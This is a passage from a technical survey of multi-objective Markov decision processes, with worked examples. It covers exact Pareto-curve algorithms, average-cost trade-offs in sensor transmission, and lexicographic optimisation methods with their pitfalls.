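Vₖ₊₁(s) = ND { r(s, a) + λ · Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · v(s′) }.

The set in braces contains one vector for each action a available in s and each choice of vectors v(s′) from Vₖ(s′), one per next state s′. The operator ND deletes dominated vectors, which aren't needed because replacing a continuation with one that dominates it cannot lower any payoff.

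As an example of one step, let λ = 1/2 and suppose s has two actions. Action a earns (1, 0) and leads to t or u with probability 1/2 each. Action b earns (0, 1) and leads to t. The current sets are {(4, 0), (0, 4)} for t and {(8, 0), (2, 2)} for u.

| Action | Vector for t | Vector for u | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | (4, 0) | yes |
| a | (0, 4) | (8, 0) | (3, 1) | yes |
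| a | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (2.5, 0.5) | no, (3, 1) dominates it |
| a | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | yes |
| b | (4, 0) | | (2, 1) | no, (3, 1) dominates it |
| b | (0, 4) | | (0, 3) | yes |

Two sets of two vectors have produced a set of four, and in general an action with n possible next states, each with a set of m vectors, gives mⁿ candidates. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the number of candidate strategies in White's method grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even with a single state. Suppose action a earns (1, 0) and action b earns (0, 1), again with λ = 1/2. After k steps the 2ᵏ sequences of actions give 2ᵏ different vectors with the same sum, so none dominates another. After 20 steps the set has more than a million vectors.

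Suppose the process is known, payoffs are discounted, and no reward exceeds R in absolute value. The rewards after step k then change each payoff by at most λᵏR/(1 − λ), so the k-step sets are that close to the sets for the infinite process. Luo, Li and Pappas (2025) write in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* that existing algorithms that compute many strategies in one run give no formal guarantee of quality, but this bound is such a guarantee.

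### Keeping only the convex hull

A decision maker who may randomise does not need every vector in the table. An equal mixture of (3, 1) and (0, 3) gives (1.5, 2), which dominates (1.5, 1.5). Convex hull value iteration, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan introduced in 2008, therefore keeps only the vectors that are best for some choice of weights. In the table these are (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 3). In the one-state process, two vectors remain after every step instead of 2ᵏ.

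For any fixed weights, the largest weighted sum in the set for s is the value that ordinary value iteration would compute, so one run of the set-valued recursion gives the results of value iteration for all weights. Combining sets also takes less computation than before. With two payoffs, combining hulls with m and n corners gives a hull with at most m + n − 1 corners, because one can sort their sides by slope and join them. The number of corners can still grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, as in the routing construction of Etessami and colleagues.

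Like ordinary value iteration, the recursion may only approach the answer for an infinite-horizon process. In the one-state process, the best first payoff after k steps is 2 − 2/2ᵏ, always below the true value of 2. To get an exact result, one can evaluate the memoryless strategies found by the recursion and apply one more step to their vectors. If the convex hulls do not change, they are correct. Here the candidate vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2). One step gives (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and (1, 1) lies between the other two, so the hull is unchanged.

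### Why neighbouring corners differ in one state

The second family of methods relies on the geometry of the payoff set. For discounted sums with a common discount factor, the possible visit frequencies form a polytope whose corners correspond to pure memoryless strategies. The payoffs are linear in the frequencies, so the payoff set is also a polytope, and pure memoryless strategies attain all its corners. Li and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, the strategies at the two ends of an edge of the payoff polytope differ in only one state.

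We can see why by asking what a single change of action does. Let π be a pure memoryless strategy at a corner and V(s) its payoff vector from state s. The gain of action a in s is

g(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ · Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′) − V(s).

This is the change in the payoff vector if the decision maker uses a once in s and then follows π. Now let τ be any other strategy. If we add up the discounted gains along a play of τ, all the V terms cancel except the first one. Taking expectations gives

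payoff vector of τ − payoff vector of π = Σ x(s, a) · g(s, a),

where x(s, a) are the visit frequencies of τ.

If τ differs from π only in using a in s, the sum has one term, so the payoff vector moves in the direction g(s, a). Every other strategy moves it by a non-negative combination of such directions. The direction of an edge that starts at π's corner is not a non-negative combination of other directions, so a strategy on this edge can only add actions whose gains point along the edge. If no two gains are parallel, there is only one such action, and the strategy at the other end of the edge differs from π in one state.

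Parallel gains are a coincidence when the rewards can take arbitrary values. The reward of an action that π does not use affects only that action's gain, so changing the reward slightly can change the direction of that gain without affecting the others. Li and colleagues state the result for all transition probabilities and rewards except a set of volume zero. They prove it differently, by showing that the strategies on an edge are state-by-state mixtures of the two strategies at its ends, and that the payoffs of such mixtures almost never form a straight line if the two strategies differ in several states.

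The theorem assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the start state. Without this assumption, π's action in a state that it never visits is arbitrary, and a search that changes one state at a time can stop before it finds every corner. Suppose that the process starts in s. One action in s earns (1, 0) and stays there, and the other earns (0, 0) and leads to u. In u, the process stays forever and earns (0, 0) at each step under c or (0, 4) under d. With λ = 1/2, staying in s gives (2, 0), and moving to u and using d gives (0, 4). If the search starts from the strategy "stay in s, use c in u", changing only the action in s gives (0, 0), and changing only the action in u still gives (2, 0), so the search doesn't find the corner (0, 4).

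### Searching from corner to corner

Li and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm:

1. Choose positive weights and find a pure memoryless strategy that maximises the weighted sum. It lies on the Pareto curve. Put it in a queue.
2. Take a strategy from the queue and evaluate all strategies that differ from it in one state. Discard those that another of them dominates.
3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining vectors and the current one, and find the faces that meet at the current vector.
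4. Keep the faces that belong to the Pareto curve, and add their unexplored corners to the queue. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

Consider two states, s and t, each of which the process never leaves. Let λ = 1/2, and let the process start in each state with probability 1/2. The payoff vector is then the reward chosen in s plus the reward chosen in t. The options are (3, 0) or (2, 2) in s, and (2, 0) or (0, 1) in t. With equal weights, the best strategy chooses (2, 2) and (2, 0), which gives (4, 2). Changing the choice in s gives (5, 0), and changing the choice in t gives (2, 3), both of which are new corners. From either one, changing a single choice leads to only one unexplored strategy, with the vector (3, 1), which (4, 2) dominates. The search ends with all three corners after solving a single optimisation problem.

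For two payoffs, joining neighbouring corners completes the curve. With three or more, step 4 needs a test, because an edge can belong to the curve when none of the flat faces around it does. Suppose the payoff set has corners (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The curve is the edge between the first two. The flat faces that meet at this edge have outward normals (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2). Neither normal is positive in every component, so neither face belongs to the curve. But three times the first normal plus the second is (1, 1, 1), and under these weights both ends of the edge score 3 and the other corners score less. Li and colleagues prove that a face of any dimension belongs to the curve exactly when some non-negative combination of the normals of the flat faces that meet there is positive in every component. A small linear program can check this.

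Ties need care even when a theorem covers almost all processes, because people often write models with round numbers, zero rewards or identical components. If the second option in t earns (0, 4) instead of (0, 1), the four vectors (5, 0), (4, 2), (3, 4) and (2, 6) lie on one line. The corners are (5, 0) and (2, 6), and their strategies differ in both states. Starting from (5, 0), the search reaches (3, 4), which lies between its neighbours (5, 0) and (2, 6). A program that looks for faces meeting at a corner may find none there and stop. Li and colleagues give no rule for this case. The search can instead keep making one-state changes that move further along the same edge. Such a change exists until the search reaches the end of the edge, by the same reasoning that shows policy improvement works for a single payoff.

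### The cost of the search

Let N be the number of corners on the curve, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The search evaluates S(A − 1) strategies at each corner, and each evaluation solves linear equations in S unknowns, so the total time grows like N·S⁴·A, plus the time to compute the hulls. Li and colleagues compare this with optimistic linear support, a weighted-sum method that always tries the weights with the largest possible improvement. That method solves a full optimisation problem for each corner and maintains a growing list of weight vectors.

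They conclude that their search takes less computation in all cases, but their bounds alone do not prove this, because both contain the term N·S⁴·A. The search can also be made faster than their bound. A one-state change alters one row of the linear equations, so a program can invert the matrix once per corner and update the result for each change. For a fixed number of payoffs, the evaluations at one corner then take time proportional to S³ + S²A instead of S⁴A.

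In experiments with three payoffs, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, the algorithm found every face of the curve. Li and colleagues checked this by enumerating all pure memoryless strategies, about 5.8 million for 8 states and 7 actions. With four payoffs, optimistic linear support slowed down sharply as the number of actions grew, but the algorithm did not. The algorithm was also faster than optimistic linear support on small grid worlds with random rewards.

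The number of corners, N, limits the method more than the work at each one. With three payoffs, 10 to 50 states and 10 to 20 actions, N grew roughly in proportion to S³A. Combined with the bound from Li and colleagues, this means the running time grows like S⁷A², so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 128. Li and colleagues nonetheless take the growth of N as evidence that the algorithm scales well.

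### Average costs

Luo and Pappas extend the geometric results to long-run average costs, which are to be minimised. They assume that the process is finite and unichain, which means that each memoryless strategy has a single set of recurring states, where the process ends up wherever it starts. The linear program for mean payoffs then needs only its stationary part. The long-run frequencies form a polytope whose corners correspond to the pure memoryless strategies, and strategies at neighbouring corners differ in the action they choose in one state.

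This theorem is about the polytope of frequencies and holds even when there are ties. Ties still matter for the payoff set. In the example with four vectors on a line, the frequencies form a square, which maps to a single edge of the payoff set. The ends of that edge are the images of opposite corners of the square.

Let π₁ and π₂ be neighbours that differ only in state i, and let ν₁ and ν₂ be the shares of time that the process spends in i under each. To reach the point b·(vector of π₁) + (1 − b)·(vector of π₂) on the edge between them, the decision maker randomises only in i, choosing π₁'s action with probability

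α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

For example, let ν₁ = 1/2 and ν₂ = 1/10. The midpoint of the edge requires α = 5/6. With α = 1/2, π₁ would have a weight of only 1/6, because the process returns to i after 2 steps on average under π₁ and after 10 under π₂.

Luo and Pappas state that the edge between two neighbouring corners on the curve always belongs to the curve, but this is not always true. Suppose that the decision maker faces the choice from the three-action example at every step and earns the vector of the chosen action. The strategies that always choose a₁ and always choose a₂ are both on the curve and differ in one state, but the edge between them is not on the curve. An algorithm therefore needs the face test here too.

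They also state that a corner has at most S(A − 1) neighbours, but this can be false if some strategies stop visiting some states. Suppose the process can stay in one state or go round a loop through three others, each with two actions. Staying is a neighbour of all eight pure strategies that go round the loop, but S(A − 1) is 4. As in the discounted case, a search that changes the action in one state at a time can then miss corners.

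Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor that tracks a physical system and sends its estimates over an unreliable channel. The two costs are the average estimation error at the receiver and the share of time steps in which the sensor transmits. The state is the time since the last successful transmission. Earlier work had shown that, for every weighted sum of the costs, a threshold strategy is optimal, in which the sensor stays silent until the state reaches a certain value and then transmits until a packet arrives. Each corner of the curve is therefore a threshold strategy, and its neighbours have the next higher and next lower thresholds. One can trace the curve by evaluating the thresholds in order, without solving any optimisation problem.

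If a packet arrives with probability 0.3, a sensor that waits n steps after each success transmits in a share 1/(1 + 0.3n) of all steps, which is 77% for n = 1 and 25% for n = 10. In an example that tracks a two-link robot arm, one threshold is optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying several penalties in this range would return the same point on the Pareto curve each time.

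The exact curve also helps when the total cost is not a weighted sum, for instance because frequent transmission wears out the hardware disproportionately. Luo and Pappas show that if the total cost rises with each of K costs, the best strategy lies on the curve and mixes at most K pure strategies. In their example with an S-shaped penalty on transmissions, the optimum lies between two vertices of the curve.

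### SPLIT, an algorithm for two average costs

Luo and colleagues study two average costs in processes that may have infinitely many states. Let J be the performance cost and F the use of a resource, such as the share of steps with a transmission. For a given weight c, a solver minimises J + cF. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches for the values of c at which the optimal strategy changes. These values give the slopes of the curve, that is, how much J falls for each extra unit of the resource.

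For example, suppose the corners are J = 10 at F = 0, J = 4 at F = 0.25 and J = 2 at F = 1. J then falls by 24 per unit of F on the first segment and by about 2.67 on the second, so each unit of the resource improves performance nine times as much on the first segment.

SPLIT picks which prices to try the same way the weighted-sum algorithm of Forejt and colleagues picks its weights for two payoffs. Luo and colleagues add a proof for infinite state spaces and unbounded performance costs. They assume that some memoryless strategy has a finite average cost and keeps returning to every state, with finite expected return times. They also assume that only finitely many states have a cost below any given value, and that the resource cost is bounded.

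In their method for mixing neighbouring corners, the decision maker picks a state that recurs under both strategies, draws one of the two at each visit to that state, and follows it until the next visit. The strategies may differ in more than one state. The formula for the probabilities again corrects for the different return times.

The number of optimisation problems that SPLIT solves grows linearly with the number of slopes. In tests on a sensor that reports the condition of a machine, it solved 58 problems when the machine had 2 conditions and 257 when it had 12. A grid of 100 transmission budgets required solving 3,900 in every case and gave only an approximation. The comparison did not include the algorithm of Forejt and colleagues, which would have been a harder test than a grid. SPLIT is exact only up to a tolerance, 10⁻³ in these tests, so it can overlook a corner that improves the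 total cost by less than that.

### When an exact curve is worth its cost

An exact curve is most useful when it has few corners and the decision maker's requirements change often. A sensor can store the corner strategies in a table, and when its transmission budget changes, it only has to look up two neighbouring corners and a mixing probability. The curve can also show that a budget is larger than necessary. In the machine example, a designer might ask for an estimation cost of at most 10 with transmissions in at most 20% of the steps. A solver that minimises the cost under this budget would transmit in the full 20%, but the curve shows that 2% is enough to keep the cost within 10.

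With three or more payoffs, the curve usually has so many corners that an approximation is the better choice, unless the process has a special structure such as thresholds. Exactness also matters less when the transition probabilities are estimated from data, because the curve is then exact only for the estimated process, and the estimation error may be larger than the error an approximation would add. Li and colleagues leave the case of an unknown process to future work.

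## Lexicographically optimal strategies

A decision maker who ranks the payoffs by priority needs only one point of the Pareto curve, the lexicographic optimum, and can find it without computing the rest. The usual approach optimises the payoffs in order of priority, at each step considering only strategies that are optimal for the earlier payoffs. One can describe these strategies by a constraint on their total payoff or by a list of the actions they may use.

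### One linear program per payoff

The first method uses the linear programs over visit frequencies. For discounted sums with a common factor, it maximises Σ r₁(s, a) · x(s, a) and calls the result v₁. It then adds the constraint

Σ r₁(s, a) · x(s, a) ≥ v₁

and maximises the second payoff, and so on. With d payoffs it solves d programs, so the time is polynomial. The method also works for reachability and mean payoffs, with their own programs. In the three-action example with P₁ ranked first, the first program gives 0.6. The second must satisfy 0.6y₁ + 0.5y₃ ≥ 0.6, which forces y₁ = 1, so the probability of reaching P₂ is 0.

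For discounted sums, each added constraint restricts the polytope of frequencies to one of its faces. The corners of a face are also corners of the whole polytope, so a solver that returns a corner gives a pure memoryless strategy. Main and Randour prove that, if all expected payoffs are finite, then for every strategy there is a pure strategy that is at least as good in the lexicographic order.

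If rounding makes the computed value of v₁ slightly too large, the next program has no solution. If it makes the value slightly too small, the next program admits strategies that are not quite optimal for the first payoff.

### Keeping only the optimal actions

The second method works on the process itself. Let V₁(s) be the best first payoff from state s. For discounted sums, the method keeps action a in s if

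r₁(s, a) + λ · Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V₁(s′) = V₁(s)

and deletes it otherwise. It then optimises the second payoff in the smaller process, deletes actions again, and continues with the third. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, trace the idea to work by Mitten in 1974 on processes with a finite horizon, which Sobel extended to infinite horizons in 1975.

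For example, let λ = 1/2. In state s, action a earns (2, 0) and ends the process, while b earns nothing and leads to t. In t, actions c, d and e earn (4, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 10) and end the process. The best first payoff is 4 in t and 2 in s, where a and b tie, so the method deletes only e. Among the remaining actions, the best second payoff is 3 in t and 1.5 in s. The optimal strategy from s therefore plays b and then d, earning (2, 1.5). Playing e instead of d would earn (1.5, 5), which ranks lower.

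To prove that the method is correct, we can reuse the gains from the previous section. Let g₁(s, a) be the left side of the equation above minus the right side. For every strategy τ with visit frequencies x(s, a),

first payoff of τ − V₁(s₀) = Σ x(s, a) · g₁(s, a).

No gain is positive, because V₁ is the best possible payoff. The kept actions are those with gain 0, so the sum is 0 exactly when τ has probability 0 of ever using a deleted action. The strategies of the smaller process are therefore exactly the optimal strategies for the first payoff, including those that randomise or use memory. The same argument applies to each later payoff.

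The two methods are closely related. A solver for the first linear program also returns the reduced cost of each variable, which is the loss in the first payoff per unit of that variable. For discounted sums, the reduced cost is −g₁(s, a). One can therefore delete the variables with non-zero reduced costs instead of adding a constraint.

The proof uses only the first payoff, so the second may have a different discount factor. Different discount factors make achievability queries hard, but they don't complicate computing the lexicographic optimum, since each pass solves an ordinary problem with one payoff.

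### A loop that looks optimal

The proof uses discounting in one place. Adding up the gains over the first n steps leaves a final term λⁿ · V₁(sₙ), which tends to 0 if λ is less than 1. Reachability has no discounting, and V₁(sₙ) is the highest probability of reaching the target from sₙ. Using only kept actions preserves this probability on average, but a strategy can do so forever without reaching the target.

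Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, give an example. They study games with an opponent, and a Markov decision process is the case without one. In the part of their example where only the decision maker moves, state r has three actions:

- The first leads to q, from which the process returns to r.
- The second leads to t or u with probability 1/2 each.
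- The third leads to t or v with probability 1/2 each, and v leads to u or w with probability 1/2 each.

The process never leaves t, u or w. The first priority is to reach t, and the second is to avoid both t and u forever.

The second and third actions reach t with probability 1/2. The first action leads back to a state with value 1/2, so it also satisfies the equation, and the method keeps all three actions. It then optimises the second payoff by choosing the loop between r and q, which avoids t and u with certainty. This gives (0, 1), whereas the third action achieves the lexicographic optimum, (1/2, 1/4). Linear programs avoid this error because they constrain the probability of reaching t, and an endless loop adds nothing to that probability.

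If the process cannot leave the target once it enters, a strategy is optimal for reachability exactly when it uses only kept actions and, with probability 1, the play eventually enters either the target or a state from which the target is out of reach. Under kept actions, the expected value of V₁(sₙ) equals V₁(s₀) for every n. If with probability 1 the play ends up in the target, where V₁ is 1, or in a state where V₁ is 0, this expected value tends to the probability of reaching the target, which is therefore V₁(s₀). If instead plays stay elsewhere forever with probability p > 0, then V₁ is always at least some m > 0 on these plays, so the probability of reaching the target is at most V₁(s₀) − p · m.

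### Trying everything before settling down

Chatterjee and colleagues repair the method by enforcing the second condition. They define a final set, which contains the targets of all earlier reachability payoffs and the states from which an optimal strategy can no longer reach any of them. In the example it consists of t, u, v and w. When the algorithm comes to a safety payoff, which is the probability of avoiding certain states forever, it does the following:

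1. Compute the best safety probability of each state in the current process. For t, u, v and w, these are 0, 0, 1/2 and 1.
2. Find the strategy that maximises the expected value of this number at the first state of the final set that the play enters.
3. Delete the actions that are not optimal for step 2. Follow the strategy from step 2 until the play enters the final set, and the safety strategy from step 1 afterwards.

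In step 2, the loop scores 0 because it never enters the final set. The second action also scores 0, and the third scores 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, which is the correct value.

A reachability payoff needs no such extra step. In states where the new target is out of reach, every action is equally good for the new payoff, so the algorithm records the earlier strategy there, which continues to pursue the earlier targets. In total, the algorithm solves one single-payoff problem for each reachability payoff and two for each safety payoff.

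If the process can leave a target, a strategy has to remember which targets it has already visited. Suppose that state p has one action that leads to the first target, where the process stays forever, and another that leads to the second target and then back to p. The best strategy visits the second target, returns to p and then goes to the first, although the first is more important. Chatterjee and colleagues solve a separate problem for each set of unvisited targets, starting with the smallest sets. With n targets there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 such problems.

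Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, point out that deciding whether some strategy visits all n general targets with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete. Computing the lexicographic optimum answers this question, since such a strategy exists exactly when the optimum is (1, …, 1).

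Berthon and colleagues add a condition that must hold on every single play, even on plays with probability 0. In their example, a contestant on a game show can win a bike, a surfboard or both, and chooses one of two pairs of dice:

| | Red die | Green die |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 faces bike, 1 both, 3 "roll again" | 6 faces surfboard |
| Pair 2 | 2 faces surfboard, 1 both, 3 "roll again" | 2 faces bike, 2 surfboard, 2 both |

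After "roll again", the contestant may roll either die of the same pair. If the surfboard has priority, the best strategy is to take pair 2 and keep rolling its red die, which wins the surfboard with probability 1 and the bike with probability 1/3.

Now suppose that the show has to end, so the contestant must limit the number of red rolls in advance. With pair 2, the last roll may then have to be green, which misses the surfboard with probability 1/3. Only the green die of pair 1 still guarantees the surfboard, so if the surfboard has priority, the probability of winning the bike falls from 1/3 to 0. If the bike has priority, there is no optimum, because up to k red rolls with pair 1 win the bike with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which always increases with k. An algorithm for such problems must therefore first check whether an optimum exists. Berthon and colleagues do this by solving a series of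 games on graphs in which an opponent replaces chance.

### Reaching the target quickly

A strategy that maximises the probability of reaching a target can still take far too long. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, therefore maximise this probability first and then minimise the expected number of steps. They average the steps only over plays that arrive, since the others never finish. Their method has two stages:

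1. Compute the best probability V(s) of reaching the target from each state. Delete the states where it is 0 and all actions that are not optimal. Replace each remaining transition probability δ(s, a)(s′) with δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)/V(s).
2. In this new process, find a strategy that minimises the expected number of steps to the target.

The new probabilities add up to 1 because the kept actions satisfy Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′) = V(s). Suppose an action in s leads to u or v with probability 1/2 each, where V(u) = 1 and V(v) = 0.2. Then V(s) = 0.6, and the new probabilities are 5/6 for u and 1/6 for v. Among the plays that reach the target, five in six pass through u.

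Along any path from s₀ to the target, the factors V(s′)/V(s) cancel except for 1/V(s₀). Under an optimal strategy, the new process therefore gives each path its original probability conditioned on reaching the target. A strategy that may loop forever has an infinite expected number of steps in the new process, so the second stage rules it out. Both stages take polynomial time with standard algorithms.

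Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested the two-stage method on Frozen Lake, a common test problem in which a robot crosses a grid with holes and sometimes slips to the side when it moves. On one grid, Storm returned a strategy that takes 345.34 steps on average, while the two-stage method found one that averages 33.85 steps and is just as likely to reach the goal. The shortest path has 10 steps, but it passes a hole. The faster strategy moves the robot back and forth next to the dangerous cell until a slip carries it past safely.

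They also generated 100 random grids of 10 × 10 cells. Storm's strategy took at least twice as long as the two-stage one in 9 out of 10 grids, at least 10 times as long in 69%, and at least 1,000 times as long in 23%. In one grid, Storm's strategy took 149,357.57 steps on average and the two-stage strategy took 12.89. Storm's strategies were correct, since its task was only to maximise the probability of arriving, but leaving ties between such strategies unresolved can make arrival take much longer.

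The same paper treats safety as the first payoff and the mean payoff along safe plays as the second. Let V(s) be the best probability of staying safe from state s, which is 0 in unsafe states and at most 1 elsewhere. Deleting the actions that lower the expected value of V leaves exactly the strategies that are optimal for safety. If a strategy uses only the remaining actions, V(s₀) equals the expected value of V(sₙ), which is at most the probability that the play is still safe after n steps. As n grows, this shows that the strategy stays safe with probability at least V(s₀), even if it loops forever in safe states, so it is optimal for the first payoff.

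Bias optimality, a classical problem in operations research, has the same form. A bias-optimal strategy maximises the mean payoff, there called the gain, first and the bias second. The gain does not depend on any finite initial part of a play, and many strategies therefore share the best gain. The bias measures what the gain leaves out, and is the limit, as n grows, of the expected total reward in n steps minus n times the gain.

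Busatto-Gaston and colleagues suggest that their problem of reaching a target quickly may reduce to maximizing gain and then bias, and a short calculation confirms it. Each step in the target earns 1 and every other step earns 0, so the gain is the probability p of reaching the target. A play that arrives after L steps misses L rewards, so the bias is −p times the average of L over the plays that arrive. Strategies with the best gain all have the same p, so the one with the best bias has the smallest average L.

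### Can large weights replace priorities?

Instead of solving several problems in order, one could put a very large weight on the first payoff and solve a single problem. If the payoff set is a polytope, this works. Let v be the lexicographic optimum for two payoffs, and give the first payoff the weight W and the second the weight 1. A corner u scores less than v if

W · (v₁ − u₁) > u₂ − v₂.

Corners with u₁ = v₁ satisfy this because their second payoff is lower. For the others, let Δ be the smallest difference v₁ − u₁ and R the largest difference u₂ − v₂. Then every W > R/Δ selects v. In the three-action example with P₁ first, Δ is 0.1 and R is 0.8, so a weight above 8 is enough. Checking each corner separately gives the exact limit, 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is the slope of the Pareto curve next to (0.6, 0).

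For d payoffs, the weights Wᵈ⁻¹, …, W, 1 work if W is at least 1 + R/Δ, where Δ and R are now taken over all components. Suppose v is better than u by at least Δ in the first component where they differ, and that component has weight Wᵏ. Then v's weighted lead there is at least ΔWᵏ, and the later components can offset at most R · (1 + W + … + Wᵏ⁻¹), which is less.

In practice the weight W may have to be very large, because two strategies whose results depend on n coin tosses can differ by as little as 1/2ⁿ in a probability. If Δ is 10⁻⁹ and R is 100, W has to exceed 10¹¹. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 digits, so the weighted sum then loses differences in the second payoff below about 10⁻⁵. The user also has to know Δ, or a lower bound on it, before choosing W.

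A single weight vector can fail even in a small process if priorities depend on the state. Wray and colleagues allow such priorities because, for example, a tired driver of a semi-autonomous car may care most about using roads on which the car can drive itself, while a rested driver cares most about time. Suppose the decision maker chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 2) in one state, where the first payoff has priority, and between (2, 0) and (0, 1) in another, where the second has priority. The right choice in the first state requires w₁ > 2w₂ and the right choice in the second requires w₂ > 2w₁, so no nonnegative weights produce both choices. Wray and colleagues use a similar conflict to prove that the optimal strategy of their model may not be optimal for any weights.

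Even when a large weight selects the right strategy, the weighted sum does not reproduce the whole lexicographic ranking. Any mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0) that gives (0, 0) positive probability has a first payoff below 1, so it ranks lexicographically below (1, 0). Under a weighted sum with positive weights, some such mixture always has the same value as (1, 0). Expected utility theory calls this property continuity. Hausner showed that without continuity, a list of utilities in order of priority replaces the single utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to Markov decision processes and identifies a condition under which no single reward function can represent the preferences and a two-dimensional one is necessary.

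### An optimum that no positive weights select

If the payoff set has infinitely many corners, there may be no smallest difference Δ, and then no weight is large enough. The process by Main and Randour with two discount factors, mentioned in the first section, shows how this happens. The first payoff has the factor 3/4 and the second has 1/2. The rewards are as follows:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
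|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a | (1, 1) | s₂ |
| s₀ | b | (2, 0) | s₃ |
| s₀ | c | (0, 1) | s₁ |
| s₁ | a | (0, 1) | s₁ |
| s₂ | a | (0, 1) | s₂ |
| s₂ | b | (1, 0) | s₃ |
| s₃ | a | (1, 0) | s₃ |

Moving to s₁ gives the vector (0, 2), and moving to s₂ and staying there forever gives (1, 2). A strategy that collects the second payoff for r steps and then switches to s₃ gives

(1 + 4 · (3/4)ʳ, 2 − 2 · (1/2)ʳ).

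For r = 0, 1, 2 and 3, these vectors are (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and about (2.69, 1.75). They approach (1, 2) as r grows. Each is a corner of the payoff set, meaning that it is not a mixture of other points in the set.

If the second payoff ranks first, the lexicographic optimum is (1, 2), because no strategy gets more than 2 on the second payoff and (1, 2) has the largest first payoff among those that get 2. Suppose that positive weights w₁ and w₂ selected this point. Its weighted sum would have to be at least that of every vector with a switch after r steps:

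w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ w₁ · (1 + 4 · (3/4)ʳ) + w₂ · (2 − 2 · (1/2)ʳ).

This simplifies to

w₂/w₁ ≥ 2 · (3/2)ʳ for every r,

which is impossible, since the right side grows without limit. With w₂ = 1,000 and w₁ = 1, for instance, the best strategy switches after 18 steps. This gains about 0.023 on the first payoff and loses only about 0.000008 on the second, which the weight turns into a loss of 0.008. If w₁ is 0, the point (1, 2) only ties with (0, 2) and everything between them.

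Deleting actions in two passes finds the optimum. The first pass considers only the second payoff and keeps actions a and c in s₀ and action a in s₂. The second pass chooses a in s₀, because a earns 1 on the first payoff and c earns 0. The weighted-sum algorithm can get arbitrarily close to (1, 2), but all its strategies with positive weights eventually leave s₂, whereas the optimal strategy never leaves it.

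### Sudden jumps and slack

When payoffs are strictly ranked, the optimal strategy can depend on tiny differences in their values. Suppose one strategy has payoffs (1, 0) and another has (1 − ε, 10). The first is optimal for any ε > 0, but at ε = 0 the second becomes optimal and the second payoff jumps from 0 to 10. Transition probabilities estimated from data are rarely accurate enough to tell whether ε is 0 or 0.0001. Value iteration causes the same problem even when the process is known exactly, because it stops with small errors. A program that tests for exact equality may then delete an optimal action because of a rounding error.

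Wray and colleagues let the user specify a slack, the largest acceptable loss L on a payoff. With the discount factor λ, their algorithm keeps every action whose value is within (1 − λ) · L of the best. In the worst case the strategy loses this amount at every step, and the discounted total is

(1 − λ) · L · (1 + λ + λ² + …) = L.

With λ = 0.9 and L = 1, an action may lose at most 0.1. In the car example, a rested driver might rank travel time first but accept a slightly longer trip with more autonomous driving.

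The rule guarantees that the loss is at most L, but it can rule out good strategies. An action that loses 0.5 once and nothing afterwards stays well within a total slack of 1, yet the algorithm deletes it because it loses more than 0.1 in a single step. Wray and colleagues note that one can relax the bound in practice, which gives up the guarantee. When priorities vary by state, the values in each group of states depend on those in the others, and Wray and colleagues prove convergence only under an assumption that in effect requires the values to settle one group after another.

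Slack also makes the choice depend on options that the decision maker rejects. Suppose the slack is 0.1 and the options have payoffs (1, 0), (0.92, 1) and (0.84, 2). The best first payoff is 1, so the first two options qualify and the decision maker takes (0.92, 1). If (1, 0) is removed, the best first payoff is 0.92, so (0.84, 2) also qualifies and the decision maker takes it instead.

A slack of 0.01 moves the jump from ε = 0 to ε = 0.01 but does not remove it. The jump disappears if the slack L instead bounds the expected total loss in the first payoff and strategies may randomise. The task is then a numerical query with a lower bound of 1 − L on the first payoff. If ε is larger than L, the best strategy chooses the second option with probability L/ε and gets a second payoff of 10L/ε, which changes gradually with ε. This query is usually the better formulation for a decision maker who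 accepts randomisation.

### Thresholds

Another way to soften priorities is to set a threshold for a payoff and treat any value above it as equal to the threshold. Options that reach the threshold are then compared on the next payoff. With a threshold of 0.9 on the first payoff, (0.95, 10) is better than (1, 0), but (0.85, 10) is not. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced such thresholds into reinforcement learning in 1998. Unlike slack, a threshold does not depend on the best available value, so removing a rejected option does not change the choice.

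An algorithm that applies the threshold separately in every state can miss it from the start state, even when another strategy would meet it. Suppose the process moves from the start state to u or v with probability 1/2 each. In u, the decision maker can get (1, 0) or (0.5, 10), and in v only (0, 0). The threshold for the first payoff is 0.5. Both options in u meet it, so the algorithm takes (0.5, 10). The expected first payoff from the start is then only 0.25, although taking (1, 0) would have reached 0.5. The right choice in u depends on the payoffs available in v, but the algorithm compares the actions in u without using them. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines further shortcomings of this approach in learning algorithms and proposes fixes.

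### When the worst step matters most

The first priority can also be a cost that is not summed over time. For example, a robot in a narrow building may need first to avoid the most dangerous passage, then to keep its route short. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, first minimise the expected maximum cost of a step, then the expected sum of another cost.

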